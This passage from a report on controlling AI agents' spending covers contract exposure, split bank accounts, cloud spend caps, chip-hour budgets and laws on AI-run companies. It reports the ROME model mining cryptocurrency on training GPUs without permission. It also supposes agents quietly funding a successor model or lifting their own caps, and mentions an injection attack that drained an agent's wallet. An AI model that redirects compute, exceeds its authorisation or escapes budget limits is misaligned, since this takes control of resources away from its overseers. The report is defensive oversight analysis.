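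| Card reader | $40 | 48 | $1,920 |
| Freezer hire | $200 | 36 | $7,200 |
| Coffee machine hire | $250 | 36 | $9,000 |
| Minimum order of coffee beans | $400 | 24 | $9,600 |
| Deliveries | $300 | 12 | $3,600 |
| Storage unit | $220 | 12 | $2,640 |
| All ten | $1,810 | | $45,000 |

The card provider sees ten payments that total $1,810, all within the limit, but the company now owes $45,000. Under the delegation of authority in the monitor example, a department head could approve any one of these contracts, but the $45,000 total would need the chief financial officer's approval. The freezer, the coffee machine and the beans are also turning the gift shop into a café, although nobody decided to open one. A café may need different permits and insurance.

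To catch this, the company has to count each contract at its full value on the day the agent signs it:

total exposure = money spent + money still owed under contracts + unused store credit

The company can then limit the total exposure as well as each month's payments. With a total limit of $20,000, the agent would have needed a person's approval for the sixth contract, for the freezer, because it would have raised the total from $12,960 to $20,160.

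A limit on exposure doesn't restrict what the purchases are for. An agent that aimed to improve itself might rent storage, license data, pay freelancers to label it and subscribe to a model-training service. The company may have allowed each of these for other work, but together they would amount to a project to train the agent's replacement. Someone who reviewed the month's purchases together, each listed with its purpose, would be more likely to notice this than someone who approved them one at a time.

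## Who holds the account and where the revenue goes

An agent that has signed $45,000 of contracts still needs money to pay the bills. How much it has depends on the account behind its card or wallet. Account restrictions answer four questions about that account:

| Question | A strict answer | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the account? | The company | An employee owns it, and the company can't close it |
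| Who can draw on it? | The agent can draw on this account and no other | The agent can spend the company's reserves |
| Whom can it pay? | Suppliers on an approved list | Money goes to a supplier nobody has checked |
| What flows into it? | Only transfers that a person has approved | Each sale adds to the agent's budget |

Companies already ask the first three questions about their employees. They rarely ask the fourth, because customers don't pay into a salesperson's expense card. An agent that runs a shop or sells a service online may well receive customers' payments in its account.

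### A balance that refills itself

A prefunded balance limits an agent's total spending only if the agent's income goes somewhere else. Suppose a company gives an agent $10,000, and the agent earns $1,500 a day and spends $1,200. If customers pay into the same account, the balance grows by $300 a day. After 90 days the agent has spent $108,000, more than ten times what the company gave it, and the account holds $37,000.

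If customers pay into an account that the agent can't draw on, the $10,000 lasts about eight days. The agent then has to stop buying unless a person refills its account.

Some companies might prefer a compromise in which customers pay into the agent's account, and each night the bank moves the balance above $10,000 to an account the agent can't access.

| After 90 days | Income stays in the agent's account | Nightly transfer of anything above $10,000 | Income goes to a separate account, with no refill |
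|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has spent | $108,000 | $108,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent holds | $37,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Company has set aside | $0 | $27,000 | About $12,000, if sales stop when the agent does |

The nightly transfer limits how much the agent could lose in one day, which may be enough for a company that worries mostly about theft. It doesn't limit spending over the quarter. An agent in a self-funding loop could keep buying $1,200 of compute a day without anyone deciding that it should.

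The general rule is:

most the agent can spend = starting balance + income paid into its account + refills

Fireblocks calls the balance of an agent's account "a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend". This is true of an agent that only buys things, the case its guide covers. If customers paid into the same account, every sale would raise the ceiling. Scheduled refills raise it too; an automatic weekly refill to $10,000 would let the agent spend up to $520,000 a year.

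Income can also hide a problem from anyone who watches only the balance. The account in the example grows every day, so a low-balance warning would never go off. An auditor would instead compare the $108,000 that left the account with the $10,000 a person put in.

### Keeping receipts apart from payments

The first step is to open two accounts, one for receiving money and one for paying it out. The company's invoices and checkout page show only the receiving account's details. The agent can see customers' payments arrive there but can't move them. It also can't edit the account details on invoices, since one mistake could send customers' money to the paying account.

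Separate accounts don't delay purchases, but they slow refunds because the agent can't access the money it would need to return. The company can let ordinary software make refunds from the receiving account, provided that each refund goes to the original payer and never exceeds the original payment.

Next, a person puts a fixed amount, called a float, in the paying account and refills it when it runs low. The size of the float determines how often the company has to look at what the agent is doing:

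| Float | How long it lasts at $1,200 a day | Most the agent can lose between refills |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 2 days | $2,400 |
| $10,000 | About 8 days | $10,000 |
| $36,000 | 30 days | $36,000 |

The smallest float would run out over a long weekend. If the person always refilled the $10,000 float a day late, the agent would work for eight days and then sit idle for one, losing ten days of trading in 90. At a profit of $300 a day, that would cost the company $3,000, a ninth of the $27,000 it would otherwise have made.

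Before each refill, the person should check what the agent bought with the last one. If they move the week's income to the paying account without checking, the agent has the same budget as it would with a single account.

The third step is a list of approved payees. The paying account rejects payments of any size to anyone else. This delays only new suppliers, who have to wait until somebody adds them. The list should identify each supplier by bank account number or wallet address as well as by name, because a fraudster can easily email the agent claiming that the usual supplier has changed banks. Companies should think carefully before listing a large online marketplace, since that may in effect approve every seller on it.

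Finally, adding a supplier to the list takes two people. One enters the supplier's details, and the other confirms them, ideally by calling a number the company got from somewhere other than the invoice. The agent can't do either step. This might take a day, and an agent that finds a cheaper supplier on Friday evening will probably have to wait until Monday. But if a company adds four suppliers a month and each takes two people 20 minutes, the work totals less than three hours a month, compared with 20 hours a day to review 400 payments in the earlier example.

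A company with several agents can give each one its own payment account and login. Fireblocks recommends this so that an intruder who takes over one agent can't reach the others' money, and so that the company can cancel that agent's login without stopping the rest.

### How a bank ties an account to its owner

These steps assume that the company owns both accounts. Ownership of a bank account is usually easy to establish, because a bank normally asks for the company's registration documents and tax number before opening a business account, and checks the identity of the people who own or control the company. Banks call these know-your-customer checks.

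*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint. Ordinary money generally has to pass through them, so a bank, or a government acting through it, can monitor transactions, halt them or freeze an account. Gong adds that a software agent can't become a counterparty in conventional finance until somebody opens an account, passes identity and money-laundering checks, and settles who is liable for what the agent does.

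Agents can now do much of the paperwork for a business bank account, though a person may still have to approve part of it. In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco start-up, launched a service through which an agent can open a business account, issue cards, send money and manage invoices (Crawford, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*). The Miami Herald said that banks had wanted a human to sign, and that this "lock just came off". But *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), a first-hand report from the venture fund Archetype, describes an agent that completed most of the application from a single prompt but stopped at the verification documents, which a person had to sign off.

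A person's signature at that stage gives the bank someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show who will operate the account afterwards. An agent that can both send invoices and make payments from one Meow account can spend from the refilling balance described above, unless the company sets up a second account for receipts.

Meow later began helping agents form companies. Each agent can run its own limited liability company (LLC), with its own account and card, according to *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026). One advantage is that an agent's debts would normally stay with its own LLC. But a business with twenty agents could have twenty legal entities and twenty bank accounts, and a company-wide spending limit at one bank or card provider might cover only some of them.

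JBizNews reports that another firm, ClawBank, claims its agent Manfred formed an Ohio LLC without direct instructions and obtained a tax number. ClawBank builds financial services for agents and announced this on social media, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, a registration and a tax number don't make Manfred the company's owner or provide a bank account.

### Wallets and keys

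A crypto wallet can work without any identity check. The network accepts any valid transfer signed with the wallet's private key, whoever or whatever signed it, so anyone with a copy of a basic wallet's key can spend the money. The company may legally own the funds and still be unable to stop a payment. If the key leaks, the company has to move the money to a new address before someone else does, because nobody can cancel the old key.

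Marino and Juels argue that giving agents this kind of access creates new routes to harm, and they name three:

- **Autonomy.** No bank stands between the agent and the payment, so it may be impossible to block or reverse a transfer.
- **Anonymity.** Wallet addresses don't carry names. Investigators may struggle to work out which agent made a payment, or whether an agent made it at all.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, can pay a supplier as soon as it meets set conditions. The supplier doesn't need to trust the buyer or know who it is, so a firm could sell compute to an agent without realising.

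An agent called Lobstar Wilde reportedly sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of about $100. Another, AIxbt, reportedly sent about $100,000 to an attacker after a command injection attack. Both losses were worse because the transfers couldn't be reversed and because the agents had access to so much money. If each agent had held only a $1,000 float, neither could have lost more than that.

Marino and Juels also acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. People usually have to exchange crypto for ordinary money at some point, and many exchanges check identities. Issuers of some stablecoins can freeze funds. Most blockchains are public, which sometimes makes payments easier to trace. Marino and Juels reply that some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly and that criminals still use stablecoins despite the power to freeze them. Critics might also say that these are old crypto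 problems with a new kind of user. Marino and Juels answer that agents make their own errors, can pursue goals nobody gave them, and can operate in large numbers.

The main reply is that a wallet can enforce limits too. Gong agrees that a basic wallet, where one key gives complete control, is a poor fit for an agent. But he argues that programmable wallets can enforce spending limits, payee lists and approval rules outside the agent's software, and can withdraw an agent's access in an emergency. However, rules stored on a blockchain can be rigid, expensive and more public than a company would like, and they can't determine whether an approved supplier is the right one for the job.

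Marino and Juels recommend research into many of the same controls, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Programmable limits protect only the money in wallets that have them, and creating a basic wallet requires no permission. An approved payee list protects money the company already holds fairly well, because it stops transfers to unknown wallets. Income that customers send directly to a wallet the company doesn't know about is harder to protect.

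A wallet can require more than one key to approve a payment, much as a cheque can require two signatures. For example, a company could give one key to the agent and one to each of two managers, and require any two of the three for a payment. The agent can then pay only if a manager agrees. The two managers can move the money if the agent stops working, and the company keeps access to the wallet if one key is lost.

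Every payment from the shared wallet waits for a manager, perhaps overnight. To avoid that delay for routine purchases, a company could keep $30,000 in the shared wallet and a $2,400 float in a second one. Marino and Juels suggest that a "more-trusted" agent could provide the second signature instead of a person. That would be faster, but it wouldn't count as human approval.

Wang proposes another arrangement, in which a person holds a master key and the software derives each agent's key from it. The person can freeze any agent at any time.

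### Whether an AI system can own money

An AI agent can control a wallet or operate a bank account, but it can't legally own what is in it. Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Journalists and researchers sometimes write about agents that "own" crypto, but the legal owner is almost certainly somebody else. For a company's own agent, the owner is normally the company.

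Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep AI systems from being recognised as legal persons. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, 2025). AI Frontiers says such laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already lack the rights of legal persons. The laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later.

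A proposed Missouri bill would bar an AI system from being an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. The word "controller" could matter a lot to businesses, since an agent that runs a company's bank account day to day arguably controls it. A bill before the Ohio General Assembly defines the owner of an AI system as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it. Under that definition, an agent's developer and the company that uses it might both be its owners.

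AI Frontiers notes that none of the four enacted laws settles whether an AI system can run a company that owns property. The Delaware General Assembly is considering a bill that would allow this, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft dated 2 June would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Each AIC would have one member, either a person or a Delaware business, entitled to its profits.

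The draft lets the company own assets and file lawsuits, and only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a local news report, says instead that the agent itself could own assets and sue. The agent would still have a great deal of practical control. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says the company would hold and dispose of property at the agent's direction. Nay runs Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, so both have a stake in the proposal.

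An AIC that put its revenue in an account its agent could draw on would have a refilling balance. The draft requires an AIC to hold a minimum amount of capital to protect its creditors, but unlike a float, this doesn't cap the money an agent can have. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with $500,000 in cash and no debts could spend nearly $450,000 and still pass the draft's tests for cash and assets. The member could set a tighter limit in the company's operating agreement, which the agent would have to follow.

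Delaware's legislators can't take up the bill until they return in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that the committee's chair, James Comer, fears the bill could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm.

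Some researchers think AI systems should eventually be able to own property. AI Frontiers describes an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that the law could then hold advanced systems accountable. An agent with money to lose might have a reason to obey the law, which would partly address the missing deterrent discussed earlier. The same article warns that AI systems might use property rights to gain wealth and power at people's expense. A company could also no longer control an agent by moving the agent's revenue to another account, since some of that revenue would belong to the agent.

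### Income that bypasses the receiving account

Even with two accounts and a clear owner, a company can miss some of what an agent earns, most obviously non-cash income. Suppose a customer pays an agent $500 a day in credit with a cloud provider. After 90 days, the agent has received $45,000 in credit, and neither bank account shows any of it. The company needs a register of every credit balance and wallet its agents can use, and a rule that a person must release large credits, just as a person would refill a float.

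Tokens are harder to manage because their value can change quickly. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a meme token and promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. A limit on the number of tokens in that wallet would not have limited their value. A company would need to check the value regularly and move any excess out of the wallet.

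Refunds can also refill a float. A company might pay $20,000 for an annual contract from its main account, then cancel it, and the supplier might send an $8,000 refund to the agent's card. The agent then has $8,000 more to spend, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The company should direct refunds to the receiving account where the supplier allows it, and otherwise subtract them from the next refill.

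Payment processors create a different problem when they pay suppliers directly from sales, because that money never passes through the paying account or its payee list. For example, if an agent's shop takes $1,500 a day and the processor sends $600 to a supplier and $900 to the company, the receiving account would look healthy, but $54,000 would bypass those controls over 90 days. An auditor can find these payments by comparing total sales with deposits, and the company can apply the same payee rules in the processor's settings.

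The last gap is an account in an employee's name. An employee testing an agent may connect a personal card or wallet because it is quick, then forget to change it when the agent starts making sales. The bank's identity check will correctly identify the employee as the account holder. The company may not know the account exists, so its limits don't apply, and it can't instruct the bank to close the account. Auditors look for signs of this in expense claims, supplier invoices addressed to individuals, and sales with no matching deposit. If the employee leaves before anyone notices, the company may have no access to the money while its agent continues to spend it.

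## Computing power as a form of spending

An AI system can run up a large debt for compute without drawing on the company's accounts, because cloud providers usually bill after use. If the company already owns the chips, the system can put them to a new use without buying anything.

### How a software request becomes a debt

When the design team bought its monitors, people could have stopped the purchase at several points before the supplier was paid. Cloud computing leaves fewer chances:

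1. An employee opens an account with a provider and agrees to pay for whatever the account uses.
2. The employee gives the agent a credential, a secret code that lets software use the account.
3. The agent sends a request, such as one to start eight servers.
4. The provider starts the servers, and a meter records how long they run.
5. Some hours later the provider prices the usage and adds it to the bill, which it usually collects at the end of the month.

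People take part only in the first two steps, before anyone knows what the agent will ask for. If each server costs $25 an hour, and the agent starts all eight on Friday evening and leaves them running, the company will owe $12,000 by Monday morning, 60 hours later.

A three-way match doesn't help much with bills for computing power. The provider's meter produces both the delivery record and the invoice, so the two nearly always agree. A company can only catch charges for unintended jobs by comparing the bill with its own list of the jobs it meant to run.

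### Alerts, quotas, prepaid credit and spend caps

Customers can easily confuse four controls that cloud and AI providers offer:

| Control | What happens at the set amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Someone gets a message, and the service continues | Nobody may read it in time |
| Quota | The provider refuses requests above a set number or speed | It limits use, not money |
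| Prepaid credit | The service stops when the credit runs out | Automatic top-ups can refill it |
| Spend cap | The provider halts the service when its estimated cost reaches the amount | Cost data arrives late |

A budget alert is a detective control, and it is often slow. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before the notice arrives. It sends each alert about actual costs only once per budget period, so a company that misses the message gets no reminder unless it has set another threshold.

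Quotas limit how fast an agent can use computing power. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets maximum requests and tokens per minute, and the lowest standard limit for its Claude Opus 5.5 model is 400,000 output tokens a minute. At an invented price of $25 per million tokens, an agent could spend $10 a minute on output, or $14,400 a day, without exceeding the quota. Anthropic also restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow, so requests in a sudden surge may fail even below the quota. That gives the customer a little more time to notice a fault.

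Prepaid credit works like the float in an agent's payment account. According to Google's *Billing*, a customer can buy between $10 and $5,000 of credit for the Gemini API, the service through which software uses Google's Gemini models. When the balance reaches zero, the service stops for every project on the account. Processing delays can take the balance below zero, and Google then deducts the shortfall from the next purchase.

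Google recommends automatic reloading to avoid interruptions, for example adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. An agent that spends $1 a minute would then trigger a reload every 100 minutes and spend $43,200 in a 30-day month. Google also lets customers set a monthly limit on automatic reloads, which restores the ceiling on spending.

Providers set spending ceilings, but these tend to rise as the customer spends. Google stops a newly paying account at $250 a month. It automatically raises the ceiling to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed. An agent could therefore raise its company's ceiling 80-fold just by using the service. Anthropic's standard ceilings run from $500 to $200,000 a month, and customers on its Custom tier have none. A company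 needs its own lower limit because the provider's ceiling is based on the company's payment history, not its budget.

### Google's spend caps

Google introduced two kinds of spend cap in 2026. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced monthly caps on each project's Gemini API spending, where a project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's services and permissions. These caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything used in the meantime.

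Google added caps to its general cloud budgets in July. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services will act "within minutes". According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, administrators get emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. Once the estimated cost passes the full amount, Google refuses new requests but finishes the ones already running. The estimate uses list prices, which is a safe error for an agent because any discount makes the cap take effect early. A company with a 30% discount and a $10,000 cap would be cut off after about $7,000 of real spending.

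Each cap covers one service in one project. Google launched the caps for four services, and the list had not grown by November:

- the Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI
- Cloud Run, which runs customers' software
- Cloud Run functions, which runs short pieces of code

A company that uses all four in three projects needs twelve caps. If it sets each at $5,000 a month, its agents can spend up to $60,000 a month, and no cap of this kind covers the total.

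Rented chips are the most serious gap. Compute Engine, Google's service for renting servers, including ones with AI chips, isn't on the list. Even where a cap applies, it doesn't stop charges for servers and storage that are already running, and Nambi adds that fixed fees under a commitment continue too. In a self-funding loop, the cap would limit an agent that bought only access to Gemini, but not one that rented servers to train a new model.

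The block that a cap triggers also ends automatically on the first day of the next month. If a faulty agent reaches a $10,000 cap on the 29th and nobody fixes it, the service restarts on the 1st and the agent can spend another $10,000 within days. Nambi's launch post said the block would stay until somebody lifted it, so a company that relied on the post might not expect the restart.

### Working out the overrun

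A cap with a delay lets some spending through:

overrun = spending per minute × delay in minutes + cost of finishing work already under way

A ten-minute delay at $200 a minute costs $2,000. Google warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may also run past the cap. If finishing them costs another $500, the total overrun is $2,500.

Few single agents could spend $200 a minute. Jason Calacanis's agents cost $300 a day each, or about 21 cents a minute, so it would take 960 of them to spend at that rate. One such agent would overrun a cap by about $2. Large overruns are more likely to come from many copies of an agent, or from rented chips. At $3 an hour per chip, $200 a minute pays for 4,000 chips.

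| Delay | Where it could arise | One agent at $300 a day | $200 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Google's cap on the Gemini API | $2 | $2,000 |
| 12 hours | Between two updates of AWS's budget data | $150 | $144,000 |
| 24 hours | A capped Google service with no fast cost estimate | $300 | $288,000 |
| 48 hours | An alert on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | $600 | $576,000 |

The Azure figure combines two delays. Cost data usually arrives within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure compares it with the budget once every 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial*. After an ordinary AWS or Azure alert, somebody still has to read the message and stop the service, so the real loss would be higher.

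A company can allow for overrun by setting the cap below what it can afford. If its true limit is $10,000 and its agents could spend $200 a minute, a $7,500 cap leaves room for a $2,500 overrun. To choose the cap, the company needs to know the fastest rate at which its agents can spend, and a quota can limit that rate. If a quota holds them to $10 a minute, a ten-minute delay costs at most $100.

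### How other providers compare

AWS has begun to offer a spend limit that is stronger than Google's caps. It applies to a whole project and stops all of the project's resources, including rented servers with AI chips. So far AWS has released it to a limited number of customers, and the AWS guide gives no figure for the delay.

AWS also offers optional controls that act before the limit. One blocks new resources about seven days before the project would reach it, and another stops the most expensive resources about four days before. These controls suit costs that rise gradually, rather than a fault that spends a month's budget in an hour.

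Stopping everything can also destroy work. The control on expensive resources can delete a custom AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so the company has to train it again. If a project reaches its limit and nobody acts for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. AWS recommends spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. They therefore suit an agent that is being tested, but may not suit one that serves customers.

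Other AWS customers can set a budget to shut down a server automatically. AWS warns that this fails if the server belongs to a group with automatic scaling, because the scaling software starts a replacement. The company also has to withdraw that software's permission to launch servers. An auditor would want to see a test in which the servers stayed off.

Azure's budgets only send notices. Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* (2024 version) describes a limit that stops services, but only on subscriptions that come with credit. Pay-as-you-go customers couldn't turn it on. They can build their own cut-off, and Microsoft (2026) describes one for OpenAI models on Azure that is triggered by a budget, so it presumably acts no sooner than the budget data allows.

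OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that customers can set a monthly amount, but requests fail at that amount only if they also turn on a separate switch. The switch is easy to miss, and without it spending can continue past the limit. With the switch on, OpenAI expects any overrun to be small.

Anthropic lets a customer set limits for its whole organisation and for each workspace, a division of the account. A limit on the default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation's limit counts all of that usage, so a company with hosted agents should set it first.

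| Provider | Strongest automatic stop | Does it stop rented chips? | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly cap on one service in one project | Not on Compute Engine | Anyone with the spend-cap permission |
| AWS | Monthly limit on a project, for some customers | Yes | The project's owner |
| Microsoft (2024) | Limit on subscriptions that include credit | Yes, on those subscriptions | The account administrator |
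| OpenAI | Monthly hard limit on a project or organisation | Not relevant, since the limit covers model access | Anyone with permission to manage the settings |
| Anthropic | Monthly limit on a workspace or organisation | Not relevant, for the same reason | The customer, up to Anthropic's own ceiling |

### Who may lift a cap

A spend cap, like a card limit, is weak if the agent can lift it. Google lets anyone with the editor role on a project set that project's Gemini API spend cap, and a company might well give that role to an agent that builds and deploys software. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a software command that lets anyone with an administrator's key delete an organisation's hard limit. Such features are reasonable, because a company with hundreds of projects won't want to change every limit by hand, but an agent's credentials shouldn't give it access to them.

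If someone lifts a cap on Google Cloud, the cap won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Suppose a project reaches its $10,000 cap on the 10th, and a manager lifts it to finish a job that should cost $500. The agent then has no cap for the remaining 20 days unless the manager also raises the amount to $10,500.

Raising a cap authorizes more spending, so the company's delegation of authority should cover it. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's business product, partly supports this by letting members request a higher limit and letting the company review each request through Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*. Because software can handle the review, the company has to make sure that a person makes the decision.

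### The ROME incident

Dollar caps don't limit the use of chips that a company has already paid for or reserved. The clearest published example is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of ROME, an openly released AI model for tasks such as programming. The paper reports that some of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most often used for AI) set aside for training ROME mined cryptocurrency instead, using computing power to earn digital coins.

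The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an outside intruder or a faulty setting. When the violations recurred over several runs, they checked the training records and found that the violations coincided with times when ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the actions that led to the traffic.

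Nobody had asked the agent to mine, and the tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of the training, meaning roughly that the agent did it as a means to something else. The paper says the mining took compute away from training, raised operating costs, and exposed the developers to legal and reputational risk.

The incident shows an agent redirecting compute without permission, but it isn't an example of a self-funding loop, because the paper doesn't report that the mining earned anything or that the agent could have spent the proceeds. The paper also doesn't give the number of GPUs, hours or dollars involved. Later accounts have added motives and details that are worth checking against the paper. The developers didn't say that the agent wanted money, and they didn't estimate the loss.

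Network monitoring caught the problem. Ordinary financial controls would probably have missed it, because a provider charges the same for a rented GPU whether it trains a model or mines coins. The developers might eventually have noticed that training was costing more than expected, but training runs can be slow for many innocent reasons.

Comparing compute used with compute approved might not have helped either, if the records showed the mining as part of a training job. The company would also have to compare the compute used with the results. For example, if a job normally completes 100 training steps for every 1,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and then drops to 90, somebody should find out what used the other 100 chip-hours.

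ROME's developers responded by creating training examples in which the agent faces a security risk and acts safely. This training may make a repeat less likely, but it relies on the agent to restrain itself. Restricting what the servers can connect to, through a system the agent can't change, is a useful second safeguard.

### How much research AI systems lead

ROME was doing tasks that its developers had set. AI laboratories increasingly let their systems choose some of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check.

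In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

An AI system can decide how a company's chips are used even when a person sets the priorities. Suppose a person makes cheaper training a priority, and an AI system then designs and starts 800 experiments that use 500 chip-hours each. The system has directed the use of 400,000 chip-hours, worth $1.2 million at $3 per chip-hour.

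An AI system's share of the work can also differ from its share of the compute. A system that leads 26% of a laboratory's projects might use 5% of the laboratory's chips if the projects are mostly small pieces of software, or 50% if they include large training runs. To judge how much control people keep over the compute, an outsider would need to know what share of chip-hours goes to jobs that no person approved individually. A laboratory could calculate this from the records of its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips.

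### A budget measured in chip-hours

Under the simple delegation of authority described earlier, a $60,000 purchase needs the chief financial officer's approval. An AI research system with access to 2,000 of the company's chips could use the same value of compute in ten hours, at $3 per chip-hour, and no payment would take place. The company therefore needs a separate approval rule for compute it already has. For a laboratory, it might look like this:

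| Use of the company's chips | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| An experiment of up to 500 chip-hours, within the project's weekly allowance | Nobody in advance |
| An experiment of up to 20,000 chip-hours | The project's lead researcher |
| Anything larger, or an increase in the allowance | The head of research |
| Moving chips from serving customers to research | The head of research and the head of operations |
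| Training a successor to the system that made the request | A named person outside the project, whatever the size |

The weekly allowance matters more than the limit on each experiment, because without an allowance a system could run any number of experiments that each use 500 chip-hours. An allowance of 50,000 chip-hours a week would limit it to 100 experiments of that size a week.

The last two rows depend on the run's purpose, because a small run can still be important. A system might need only a few hundred chip-hours to adjust an existing model into a new version of itself, and a rule based on size alone would allow it to do so.

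Some companies may prefer to set these budgets in money, which makes it easier to compare research with other spending. Microsoft gave each division a budget for AI tokens in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026). The article describes the budgets both as targets and as a cap. The difference matters because a division can exceed a target without consequence.

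A budget in money can miss heavy use of chips the company owns, because finance staff have to invent an internal price for them. They may reasonably set that price close to zero for chips that would otherwise stand idle overnight. A research system could then use 20,000 chip-hours a night at almost no recorded cost. A budget in chip-hours would count all of them, but it needs to adjust for different kinds of chip. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one, an hour on it should count as three.

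Waiting for approval also costs money when it leaves chips idle. If 1,000 chips sit idle for 12 hours because nobody is awake to approve the next experiment, the company loses 12,000 chip-hours, worth $36,000. It can avoid most of this loss by approving a list of reserve experiments each evening, which the system can choose from but not add to.

The scheduler should enforce the allowance, just as a payment system should enforce a card limit. The research system can submit jobs, but it shouldn't be able to edit its allowance or relabel a job's purpose. Each allowance should also expire, perhaps every quarter, so that a person has to look at the results before renewing it.

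A laboratory can compare the chip-hours it has available with the chip-hours used by approved jobs, just as a company compares its ledger with its bank statement. A laboratory with 10,000 chips has 1,680,000 chip-hours a week. Suppose approved jobs account for 1,600,000 and repairs and idle time for another 50,000. The remaining 30,000 are less than 2% of the total, but they equal about 179 chips running all week on work that nobody can identify.

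## What laws, standards and AI laboratories require

A laboratory with 179 chips doing work nobody can identify has a serious control problem, but it may not have broken any law. In the main AI laws, control standards and laboratory policies, we found no express requirement that a person approve an AI system's spending. The closest equivalent must be inferred from older rules about company money, which apply mostly to listed companies.

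### When software signs a contract

US law generally holds a company to the deals its software makes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets automated systems form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract just because software helped make it, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the company.

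These laws undermine approval gates because they allow a contract to be binding without human review. If an agent signs a $7,200 freezer contract that nobody at the company has reviewed, the company probably still owes the money.

When an employee exceeds their authority, the company usually isn't bound if the supplier had no good reason to think the employee could make the deal. The company may have a weaker defence when an AI agent exceeds its limits. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court might treat the agent's order as the company's own. Courts have decided few cases about modern AI agents, and the outcome could depend on what the supplier knew. A company would strengthen its position by telling suppliers in writing that any order above $1,000 needs a named person's signature.

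The law of mistake helps only with some errors. A person who mistypes an order on a company's website can sometimes cancel it under the 1999 Act, but the Act doesn't give the same protection to a company whose own agent makes the mistake. The company would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is more likely to release a buyer or seller from a contract if the other side knew that something was wrong. A customer who persuaded an agent to sell a MacBook for $5 would therefore struggle to enforce the sale, while a supplier that sold an agent 1,000 toilet-seat covers at the normal price could enforce it without much difficulty.

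In the best-known case about a company's chatbot, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a customer who had relied on the chatbot's incorrect description of its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about C$650, and the case concerned misleading information rather than a contract the chatbot had made, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a large purchase by an AI system.

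### What directors and officers may delegate

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company's directors must be people. The board can delegate broad spending authority to committees, officers and employees, and Delaware's corporate statute doesn't forbid officers to use software that spends money. But the board can't entirely give up its responsibility for the company.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts. The statute refers to these sources as persons, so a board that relied only on an AI agent's own report about its spending might not get this protection. Having a finance officer check the report against payment records would solve this problem.

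Directors also have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks to them, and to respond to warning signs. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out this duty in the *Caremark* case in 1996, and in 2023 it held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith. A board that limits its agents to $120,000 a month and reads a quarterly report is probably safe from liability even if the agents waste all the money, but it faces a much greater risk of liability if it repeatedly ignores reports of large overruns.

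Directors therefore have a duty to oversee spending by agents, but not to approve each payment or to make sure that somebody else does.

### Internal control at listed companies

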